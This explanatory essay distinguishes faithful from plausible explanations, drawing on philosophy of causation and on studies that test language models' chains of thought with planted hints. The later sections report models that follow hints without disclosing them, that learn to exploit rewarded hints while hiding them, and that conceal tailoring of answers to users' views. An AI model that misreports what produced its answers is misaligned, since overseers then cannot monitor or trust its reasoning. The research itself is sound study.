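# Faithful explanation: what it requires, and whether people meet the standard set for language models

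## What is the difference between a faithful explanation and a plausible one?

A faithful explanation of a decision correctly describes what produced it, while a plausible one convinces the person who hears it. Many explanations are both, but neither property guarantees the other. The difference becomes important when people ask computer programs to explain their decisions.

An interviewer turns down a candidate who has a foreign accent. When a colleague asks why, she says his answers were vague, and she believes it. But she would have hired him if he had given the same answers in a local accent.

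Her reply is an explanation, here meaning an account of why a person or system produced a particular decision, answer or action. It is plausible, because vague answers are a good reason to reject someone and the colleague has no cause to doubt her, but it is not faithful, because it leaves out the accent, which determined her decision.

Real hiring decisions may well work this way. In *Political Skill*, Huang, Frideger and Pearce (2013) played 179 students a recording of a candidate for a middle-management job, with every candidate reading the same script. On a six-point scale, candidates with native accents averaged 3.62 and those with Japanese or Russian accents averaged 3.05. The students' ratings of "political skill", roughly the ability to read and influence people at work, statistically accounted for the gap, but their ratings of communication skill did not. According to an account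 published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, a review of 27 studies similarly found that employers' preference for standard accents had nothing to do with how easy the candidates were to understand.

Huang and colleagues did not test whether the students knew that the accent had influenced them, so the study identifies a cause of their ratings but does not show that they explained those ratings falsely. It also complicates the example, because a rater who said "he lacked political skill" would be naming an impression that probably did play a part, while leaving out the accent that produced it. Whether such a partial explanation is faithful depends on the exact conditions we set for faithfulness.

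An explanation can be faithful only, plausible only, both or neither. A haulage firm that turns down a driver because he has no licence, and tells him so, gives an explanation that is both. The interviewer's explanation is plausible but not faithful. If she had blamed the weather when the accent was still the cause, her explanation would have been neither.

The remaining combination, faithful but implausible, is easiest to find in machines. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The program then labelled an animal a wolf whenever it detected snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture. "It is a wolf because the ground is white" is therefore a faithful explanation of the label, even though it sounds implausible. Plausibility depends on the listener,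 however. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor before they saw any explanation, and 25 did so after the researchers showed them which parts of the image had influenced the program.

### Where the term comes from

The demand for faithful explanations is older than the use of the word "faithful" to describe them. In the 1980s programmers built expert systems, which gave advice by applying knowledge supplied by specialists, and users wanted to know the grounds for the advice. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) listed "fidelity" first. Citing Swartout (1983), they said an explanation had to reflect the system's actual knowledge and reasoning to earn trust. They worried that if a programmer wrote the explanatory text in advance, it would stay the same while the program changed, and would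 eventually misdescribe the program.

That remedy, generating the explanation from the same knowledge the system used to solve the problem, does not carry over easily to neural networks, which contain no readable rules. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore built a separate explainer called LIME. It alters an input many times (deleting words from a text, say), records the classifier's output for each version, and fits a simple model to the results. In their notation, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

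L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier and L measures how badly g imitates f on inputs close to the case x, with πₓ giving nearer inputs more weight. Ω measures how complicated g is. L is in effect a measure of unfaithfulness, and LIME trades it against simplicity. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that a completely faithful explanation is often impossible unless it is a full description of the model, and settled for explanations that are "locally faithful", meaning right about the model's behaviour in the neighbourhood of one case.

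A year later, Herman (2017) drew the same distinction in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, but called the two kinds of explanation "descriptive" and "persuasive". Descriptive explanations are as close to the model as their format allows, while persuasive ones are less accurate in order to suit the user. Herman also saw how persuasive explanations could displace descriptive ones. People trust explanations that match what they already expect, so if researchers score explanations by asking users, an explanation can score well by matching a user's mistaken expectations.

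Jacovi and Goldberg established the vocabulary in their 2020 paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language). They traced the phrase "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 book on mathematical logic, where one formal theory is interpretable in another if, roughly, a translation turns the first theory's theorems into theorems of the second. The shared wording is probably a coincidence. The machine-learning sense owes more to Ribeiro and colleagues, whom Jacovi and Goldberg credit with reinforcing the term.

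### Jacovi and Goldberg's definition

They defined plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's "true reasoning process". They complained that many researchers conflated the two or never said which one they were measuring, and called this dangerous.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to describe the program's reasoning. Suppose the program relied on the defendant's postcode, but the explanation cites his previous convictions. An implausible explanation would have made her suspicious, but this one is plausible and hides the use of his postcode, which she would have objected to. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

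Researchers therefore cannot establish that an explanation is faithful by asking readers whether it seems right, because a reader who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that an explanation is useful does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that claims to highlight the words behind each of its answers. It actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with meaningful words highlighted and would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights did not show which words led to the answers.

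Jacovi and Goldberg also criticised their colleagues for treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Researchers would find a case in which a method of explanation misdescribed the model, and pronounce the method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought such cases could always be found, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it must differ from the model's reasoning for some inputs. They called a strictly faithful method a "unicorn". They asked instead for measures of degree, which might show that a method is faithful enough to use on film reviews but not on question answering, or on one neighbourhood of inputs but not on another.

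The argument is sound, but it shows only that no method can succeed on every possible input. It does not show that the explanation of any particular decision is wrong. The haulage firm's explanation, for example, is fully faithful.

In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called this definition of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and restated it as an accurate account of causes. They examined systems in which one component selects words from a text and another makes a decision from those words alone. The selected words count as a faithful explanation under the usual definition because the second component sees nothing else. But the first component might reach its own verdict and signal it through the positions of the words it selects, regardless of their meaning. A separate program given only the pattern of selected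 positions for a set of film reviews predicted one such system's verdicts 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This does not prove that the system used the pattern, but it does show that an explanation can meet the usual definition of faithfulness and still mislead its reader.

### Language models and the explanations they write

Most of the current argument concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a language model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. To answer a question, the model produces a word, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. Its strategies for doing this emerge during training, without anyone writing them down. Anthropic, which makes Claude, admits in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that developers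 do not understand how models do most of what they do.

Unlike a wolf classifier, these models can produce their own explanations in ordinary prose. Such a self-explanation can come before or after the answer.

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, either because the user asked for it or because training encouraged it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. The model writes that it needs the third side, adds the squares of the two shorter sides to get 169, takes the square root to get 13, and sums the three sides to get 30. Each line becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next, so the chain can help produce the answer. Models often do better on hard problems when they write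 a chain of thought.

An explanation that the user requests after the answer can't have helped produce it, so it can only be a report, which may be wrong. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 internally. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The researchers suggest this happened because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it.

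A chain of thought can be unfaithful even when it comes before the answer. For a problem that involved the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found an internal step that matched the written one. For one that involved the cosine of a large number, they found no trace of the calculation written in the chain. When they supplied a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it, filling in steps that would lead there, so the chain was a rationalisation even though it was written first. Because these are a handful of cases, and Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, they show that both kinds of chain exist but not how common either is.

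*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that asking a model for an explanation can change its answer. The explanation may then describe a slightly different decision from the one the user wanted to understand.

Language models easily produce plausible explanations. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, attribute this to the breadth of human writing in the training data and to later training on people's judgements of the model's answers. Those people can tell whether an explanation reads well, but they can't see whether it is true of the model. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the push for more convincing explanations may reduce faithfulness, though they argue for this and don't measure it.

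Researchers often assume that a chain of thought is a true account of the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chains of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and found that 21.7 per cent based a method or a safety claim on this assumption. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did. A language model sorted the papers, so the percentages are rough, but some researchers are clearly not heeding Jacovi and Goldberg's warning.

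### Lies and mistakes

An explanation can be unfaithful without being dishonest. Lying means asserting what one believes to be false, and the interviewer believed the explanation. Psychologists call a sincere false account of this kind confabulation. An explanation can also be faithful but insincere. Suppose a second interviewer is convinced that he rejected a candidate over her accent, is ashamed of it, and tells his colleagues that her answers were vague. If he did in fact reject her because of the vague answers, his explanation is faithful even though he lied in giving it.

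Sincerity is harder to judge in language models, because it is unclear whether a model believes what it writes. Anthropic describes the invented cosine calculation as "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talking without caring whether what one says is true. Researchers can assess faithfulness without deciding what the model believed or intended, because they compare its explanation with the causes of the decision.

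Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. As Herrewijnen and colleagues note, a model can give an incorrect answer and still explain faithfully how it got there. A pupil who says "I added the tens and the units and forgot to carry" has the wrong sum but a faithful explanation. Claude added 36 and 59 correctly and said it had carried the 1, which is a valid method but not the one it used. Checking the answer, or even the logic of each step, therefore doesn't settle whether an explanation is faithful.

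Researchers routinely hold language models' explanations to a standard of faithfulness. What does that standard require, and do people meet it when they explain themselves?

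## What does an explanation have to get right to be faithful?

People can have a good reason for a decision without that reason having produced it. The philosopher Donald Davidson made this point in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001). On his account, someone has a reason for an action if she wants or values something and believes that the action will serve it. In one of his examples, a person poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Either motive would make sense of the poisoning, but the poisoner may be wrong about which one led to it.

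The sentence "He exercised, and he wanted to lose weight and thought exercise would do it" reports an action and a reason. Replacing the first "and" with "because" adds that the reason caused the action. Many philosophers of Davidson's time denied that reasons could be causes. They held that a reason explains an action by redescribing it, so that a driver's raised arm makes sense once we learn that he was signalling. Davidson replied that the driver may have had a reason to raise his arm, since a turn was coming up, and still have raised it for some other reason. Calling the movement a signal assumes that he raised his arm because of the turn, which is what needs explaining.

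*Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Davidson most of the credit for making the causal view dominant again. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, accepts the view but thinks its opponents have answered Davidson's challenge. Capraru argues instead that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be a staggering coincidence if their reasons did not cause their actions. The dispute matters little here, because faithfulness is by definition about causes.

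Davidson also saw that we can know a cause without knowing a general law. Someone who watches a rock hit a window knows why the window broke, even if she can't predict which blows will break which windows. Similarly, an interviewer can faithfully explain one rejection without having a rule that covers all of them.

### Testing a "because"

Davidson's essay offers no procedure for finding out which of two reasons was the cause. The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, among others, have tied causation to intervention. On their view, roughly, X causes Y if changing X, and nothing else that matters, would change Y. Barometers tend to fall when storms are coming because low air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain.

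The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out Woodward's requirements for an intervention on X that tests whether X causes Y. The intervention must take over X completely, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it. It must not influence Y except through X, as a pill does when patients recover because they expect to. Whatever prompts the intervention must not separately affect Y, and the other causes of Y must stay as they were. To test whether a candidate was rejected because of an accent, we could play the interviewer the same answers in a local accent. If the second speaker also sounded more confident, we could not tell whether the accent or the confidence mattered.

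We can write the effect of changing X from x′ to x as

Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B)

where "do" means that an intervention sets the value, and B stands for the other circumstances. B is easy to overlook, but the effect of one factor often depends on the others.

This definition relies on causal ideas, so it can't explain causation in non-causal terms. It is still testable, because we can check that an intervention was clean before we know whether X affects Y. It also allows absences to be causes. A plant can die because a gardener didn't water it, and a driver can lose his job because he doesn't have a licence.

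### A lender's decision

Suppose a bank's program gives 2 points for a good income, 1 for savings and 5 for a favoured postcode, and approves anyone who scores at least 5. An applicant who has all three scores 8 and gets her loan. When she asks why, the bank tells her that she has a good income and savings.

This is plausible, and what it says about her is true. But without the income and savings, she would have scored 5 and still got the loan. Without the postcode, she would have scored 3 and been turned down. If we count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the effect of her postcode is 1 − 0 = 1, and the effect of her income and savings is 1 − 1 = 0. Her income and savings were a good reason to approve the loan, but the bank didn't approve it for that reason.

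The table covers every possible applicant. It also shows what happens if the lender lowers the threshold to 3.

| Good income | Savings | Favoured postcode | Score | Approved at 5? | Approved at 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 8 | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 7 | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | 6 | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes | 5 | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 3 | no | yes |
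| yes | no | no | 2 | no | no |
| no | yes | no | 1 | no | no |
| no | no | no | 0 | no | no |

With the threshold at 5, income and savings never change the outcome. The program adds them up, but it approves exactly the applicants who live in the right place.

### Four proposed conditions

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions. They were writing about chains of thought, but the conditions apply equally well to the bank's explanation.

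Causal relevance means that each stated step must affect the conclusion. If we can replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step does not belong in the explanation. The applicant's income and savings both fail this test.

Causal dependence means that the conclusion must come from the stated reasoning and not, for example, from an ulterior motive. Barez and colleagues return to their triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimetres and imagine adding the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the question. A model might work through the problem as before, then copy the false total from the question without saying so. The bank's explanation has the same fault, since the approval came from the postcode.

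A complete explanation discloses all the critical causes. Barez and colleagues do not require a chain of thought to match the model's internal computation piece by piece. When the threshold is 5, "You live in a favoured postcode" is complete. "You have a good income, savings and a favoured postcode" is also complete, but it fails causal relevance because it credits two factors that made no difference.

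The remaining condition, soundness, requires the reasoning to meet the appropriate standards, such as those of logic or law. It does not belong on the list, because an explanation can faithfully describe bad reasoning. For example, a pupil who gets a sum wrong and admits forgetting to carry has explained the answer faithfully. If soundness were necessary, nobody could faithfully explain a mistake, and mistakes are often what people most want explained.

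Barez and colleagues contradict themselves on whether a faithful explanation must be sound. They write that soundness is "not a strict requirement", because a model can reason incorrectly, but then describe their four conditions, including soundness, as "jointly necessary". They include it because they would like models to reason in sound and readable ways, so that people can learn from the reasoning. That is a sensible goal, but it is a requirement on the reasoning, not on the report of it. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that researchers should be able to explain a model's wrong answers just as well as its right ones. They warn that tests which rely on the correct answers measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

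In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model writes that a triangle's longest side is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 and gets the right perimeter. The explanation is unfaithful because the model wrote one number and used another, though its unsoundness may seem to be the reason. If the model had used 16 and answered 33, the same line would have been faithful despite the error.

They summarize faithfulness in one sentence: an explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how those factors relate to one another. This summary leaves out soundness. Its second half is a better candidate for the fourth condition, as we can see by lowering the lender's threshold.

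### When either of two causes would have been enough

With the threshold at 3, the applicant still scores 8. Without her postcode she scores 3, and without her income and savings she scores 5, so she gets the loan either way. The bank refuses her only if she lacks the postcode and at least one of the other two. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that more than one cause was present and each was enough on its own.

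Simple tests of dependence give the wrong result here. Removing the postcode doesn't change the decision, and neither does removing the income and savings instead, so all of these factors appear irrelevant. If we ruled out every factor that failed the test, the approval would have no causes left, which is absurd.

The solution is to vary B, the background circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a geneticist might handle a similar problem. One group of genes produces a trait, but if it stops working, a second group switches on and produces the same trait. The geneticist therefore disables the second group before varying the first, and then does the reverse. We can do the same with the lender. While the applicant has the postcode, losing her income does not change the bank's decision. Once we take the postcode away, losing her income drops her from 3 points to 1,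 and the bank refuses her.

A faithful explanation would therefore be "Your postcode was enough, and so were your income and savings together." The explanation "We approved you for your income, savings and postcode" names every factor but wrongly implies that she needed all three. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) makes a similar demand of the accounts that language models offer as explanations of people's choices. An account with several causes has to specify whether they are rival candidates, joint contributors or steps in a chain, because otherwise adding more causes makes the account broader but no easier to test.

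Overdetermination also complicates Davidson's picture, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* summarises as the view that we have many reasons for acting as we did but only one is the reason we did it. Either pity or the wish to be rid of Charles might have been enough on its own to make the poisoner kill him, and if both motives were at work, a faithful explanation has to name both.

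A cause can also be missed when its effects cancel out. Suppose a good income earns an applicant 2 points but disqualifies her from a hardship allowance worth 2 points. Taking away her income would then leave her score unchanged, although the program used her income twice. The total effect of her income is zero, but it has a direct effect that appears when we hold the allowance fixed.

These problems affect tests of language models' explanations. One common test deletes the words that an explanation marks as important to see whether the answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume each part of the input contributes independently, which is not true of the lender at a threshold of 3. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers delete the line "144 = 12 × 12" from its chain of thought, perhaps because it has also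 memorised the answer. They conclude that such steps are not causally relevant. The same reasoning would imply that the applicant's postcode was irrelevant. An unchanged answer shows that the model did not need the step, but the model may still have used it.

Imagine a second lender whose program checks the postcode first and approves the applicant at once if it is a favoured one. Otherwise, it checks for both a good income and savings. Its decisions match the last column of the table in all eight cases, but it approved our applicant because of her postcode, without looking at her finances. "Your income and savings were enough" is true in the sense that they would have got her approved if her postcode had not, but they played no part in the decision.

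Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the research on faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two lenders are a counterexample. They would make the same decisions however we changed the applicant's details, so we would have to look inside the programs to tell them apart.

### How much detail is enough?

A complete account of the lender's decision would include every line of code and every voltage in the computer. People usually want a simpler account, so we need a way to tell when one is still correct. In one approach, called causal abstraction, a simple account of a complicated process is correct if we can match its parts to parts of the process, and changing a part in the account has the same result as changing the matching part in the process.

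*Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, a 2024 survey, credits Atticus Geiger and colleagues with bringing this idea to neural networks, along with a test called the interchange intervention. Suppose a neural network makes the loan decisions, and a researcher proposes that it approves people who have either a favoured postcode or strong finances. She also proposes that a certain set of numbers inside the network represents "strong finances". She runs the network on an applicant with strong finances and no favoured postcode, and records those numbers. Then she runs it on an applicant with neither, replacing those numbers with the recorded ones. If her account is right, the network should now approve the second applicant. If many such swaps come out as predicted, she has good evidence that her account describes how the network decides.

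Geiger and colleagues argue in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that this framework provides a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, so they do not require a chain of thought to put every internal operation into words.

We can use causal abstraction to test whether an account is right at a given level of detail, but not to choose the level. "We approved you because your score reached the threshold" is a correct abstraction of the lender's program, but the applicant can't learn from it whether her postcode mattered. Wang argues that an explanation has to specify its target before anyone can test it. Here the target depends on the question, and a woman who asks why she got a loan wants to know which facts about her mattered.

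### Useful falsehoods

Some simplified explanations also include false claims about the process. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that we should not rely on them when the stakes are high. She thinks that trying to explain opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm, and that developers should instead build models people can understand.

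Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends explainers such as LIME, which imitate a complicated model with a simple one. He reconstructs the worry behind views like Rudin's as the "rationalization objection", according to which such an explainer probably provides no significant understanding, because it calculates its answers differently from the original model and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher accepts that LIME differs in both ways, and adds that nobody would need the original if a simple model imitated it perfectly, but he denies that these differences make significant understanding unlikely.

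Fleisher's reason is that scientists often learn from false models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature by treating its molecules as non-interacting. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing bat population to explain why vampire bats feed their hungry neighbours. Fleisher calls such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. Good ones make a model simple enough to grasp, show that a factor makes no difference by setting it to an obviously false value such as zero, or leave out some causes so that we can see the effect of another.

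The lender's program illustrates flagging. If we fit the best weighted sum to the eight applicants in the table, as a crude version of LIME would, then with the threshold at 5 we get a weight of 1 for the postcode and 0 for income and savings. These weights describe exactly what determines the decision, but they misdescribe the program's arithmetic, which awards points for all three. With the threshold at 3, the same method gives weights of 0.75 for the postcode and 0.25 each for income and savings. These correctly rank the postcode first, but we can't tell from them that the postcode is sufficient on its own.

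Idealisations can also mislead. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers Rudin's claim that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong" much as Fleisher does, by replying that science has never demanded strict fidelity. But *SIDEs* also describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution from 2021. To save computation, the Dutch health institute treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed the simplification. When the ideal gas law works well, the interactions it ignores barely affect the pressure, whereas the Dutch simplification distorted the comparison between roads and farms that people wanted to make.

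Fleisher's argument is convincing but limited, because understanding comes in degrees and an account can provide some of it without being faithful. He admits that his signs of a good idealisation are fallible, since a mistake can also make a model simpler, and that LIME and rival methods often rank different features as most important to the same decision. He also insists that if a bank tells an applicant it refused her because her income was too low, her income must be what drove the decision.

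Rudin's claim that such explanations must be wrong is too strong if it covers explanations of single decisions. "Your postcode" is an exact answer for our applicant when the threshold is 5. Her practical concern is harder to dismiss, because it is difficult to check whether an answer is right when the model is opaque. But readable models need checking too. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that researchers have to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Many had thought they could read a network's reasoning from its attention mechanism, which weighs the words of a text, until later work cast doubt on this. Even with the lender's fully readable program, someone could see that income earns 2 points and wrongly conclude that it must have helped. Barez and colleagues add that language models designed to be readable would currently have to be impractically large to match ordinary ones.

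### What a faithful explanation may leave out

A faithful explanation may leave out any factor that made no difference in any relevant combination with the others, even if the process took it into account, as with income when the threshold is 5. The explanation may also leave out details of how the process runs, such as the order in which the program adds up the points, as long as it still gets right what would happen if one of the factors it mentions were different. It can also omit background conditions that nobody is asking about, such as the bank having money to lend.

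A faithful explanation must not leave out a factor that helped produce the decision just because another factor would have been enough. With the threshold at 3, the first lender's explanation has to mention the postcode, even though removing the postcode alone would not have changed the decision. An explanation also must not simplify in a way that shifts responsibility from one cause to another, as the Dutch model did.

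One way to test an explanation is to ask what someone who relied on it would expect if circumstances changed. Suppose our applicant believes that the bank approved her because of her income and savings, and she moves to a cheaper district before applying again. She would expect to be approved, but with the threshold at 5, the bank will refuse her.

The same check helps with the accent experiment by Huang and colleagues. Suppose a student says she gave a candidate with a foreign accent a low rating because he lacked political skill. Her belief may well have lowered the rating, and as Davidson notes, a belief can explain what someone did whether or not it is true. Her answer would be faithful if we asked which of her impressions lowered the rating, but not if we asked what it was about the candidate that lowered it, because he would probably have scored higher reading the same script in a local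 accent.

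## How are language models' explanations tested, and what do the tests find?

Researchers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, so they make a change, such as adding a misleading cue to the question, altering one of its facts, or editing the model's chain of thought, and see whether the answer changes. They then compare what changed the answer with the model's explanation. When no such change would show whether the explanation is faithful, they try to trace the computation inside the model.

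### The hint test

Suppose a model answers a four-option chemistry question with B. A researcher starts a new conversation and asks the same question, but adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model now chooses D, the professor's opinion probably changed its answer. If the model's chain of thought discusses only chemistry, it leaves out something that helped decide the answer.

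The researcher keeps only the cases in which the second answer differs from the first and matches the hint, and calculates

disclosure rate = (answers the hint moved, where the chain acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all answers the hint moved)

If a hint changes 100 out of 500 answers, and 25 of the 100 corresponding chains of thought acknowledge the hint, the acknowledgement rate is 25 per cent. The rate excludes the other 400 answers because the hint did not visibly change them.

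In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested language models with a design similar to those psychologists had long used on people. As Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin's team reordered the answer options in a prompt's examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of reasoning tasks, and the models' explanations supported the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

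Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers tried six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models during training for exploiting hints. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

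### Results on newer models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. He used 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from MMLU, a broad exam collection, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across 41,832 runs, the hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not reliably higher for larger models.

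The results depended heavily on the kind of hint and the method of scoring. In Young's main method, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain of thought relied on the hint to reach its answer. His second method searched each chain for words that pointed to the hint, such as "professor", and counted any match as an acknowledgement. It sent only the remaining chains to a panel of three models.

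| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
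| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's row shows why scoring is difficult. Suppose a chain mentions that a professor favours D and then derives D from chemistry. The word search would count this as disclosure, but a judge looking for reliance might not, because the chain gives the chemistry as the reason. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young compared three scoring methods on the same 10,276 cases. Their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and on the professor hint two of them agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

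This also makes it hard to say whether models have improved since 2025. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, almost twice what Chen and colleagues reported. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, and the model itself may have changed. Redwood Research (2026), in *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work*, also failed to reproduce the original DeepSeek-R1 figures. It found far more disclosure than Chen and colleagues had when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the chains, but came close to their result when the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same chains, so the 25 and 39 per cent figures depend partly on which model is the judge.

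The results also depend on which text counts as the explanation. Using a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the search found references in 93 per cent of the chains and none of the answers.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the test on 30 models, including ten from Anthropic, ten from OpenAI and four from Google. Anthropic had written in documents accompanying its 2025 models that such tests were no longer informative, because the models had largely stopped using hints. Redwood found that every model still followed some hints, though newer Claude models did so less than older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, switched to the wrong answer on 24 per cent of the eligible questions when the hint was a small black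 square beside one option.

All 30 models disclosed hints more often when the hint was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap is an artefact, because researchers can test a correct hint only on questions the model first got wrong, and a model sometimes gets such a question right on a second attempt without help. After Redwood removed questions where this happened, the median gap was still 19 points. Young cites a larger gap from Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and under 2 per cent of helpful ones.

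Models may mention wrong hints more often than correct ones because a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own reasoning, and the conflict appears in the chain of thought. A correct hint is consistent with a good argument, so the model can write out the argument without mentioning the hint. If this is right, tests that use only wrong hints, as Young's did, will overstate how often models disclose what helped them.

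Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models on 60 GPQA questions each. They chose questions the model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, then planted a wrong answer in a tag beside the question. They counted how often the model gave the planted answer without acknowledging the tag, and subtracted how often it chose that option when no answer was planted. The difference was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 for GPT-5.5. These figures are shares of all the questions, not just of those where the answer changed, so they are not comparable with Young's rates.

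How often a model followed hints did not predict how often it hid them. Gemini 3 Flash followed the most hints but disclosed them at an average rate, while GPT-5.5 followed a moderate number and disclosed the smallest share. Redwood similarly found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them. But OpenAI shows outsiders only a summary of these models' chains of thought, as Google does for Gemini and Anthropic for its recent Claude models, so some of the missing hints may have been in the full chains.

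Dhoot and colleagues also looked for when in training concealment appears. They compared successive published versions of OLMo 3 on 100 questions. After the stage in which the model learns to imitate example responses, it followed hints most often but was also most likely to disclose this. It often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint differed, and wrote that it was following the hint anyway. After the next stage, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse responses, it followed fewer hints. When it did follow one, it more often constructed an argument for the hinted answer and presented the argument as its own. The comparison covers only one family of models, so other training methods may have different effects.

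### Beyond exam questions

In ordinary use, a model is more likely to be influenced by what it learns about its user than by an answer key hidden in the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models...*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They added evidence of the user's views, either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool that had looked something up, such as the user's emails. The evidence was either a plain summary of those views or raw material from which the model had to infer them.

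In the cases Gema and colleagues analysed, between 43 and 58 per cent of answers followed the user's preference, depending on how the model received the evidence. They then checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the user's views. All 15 models stated this less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from a user message, with differences ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. A second judge gave higher disclosure rates for every model, but the main pattern was the same.

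Asking for better explanations didn't reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of relevant information and describe how it shaped the answer, the gap in undisclosed tailoring narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of those seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message.

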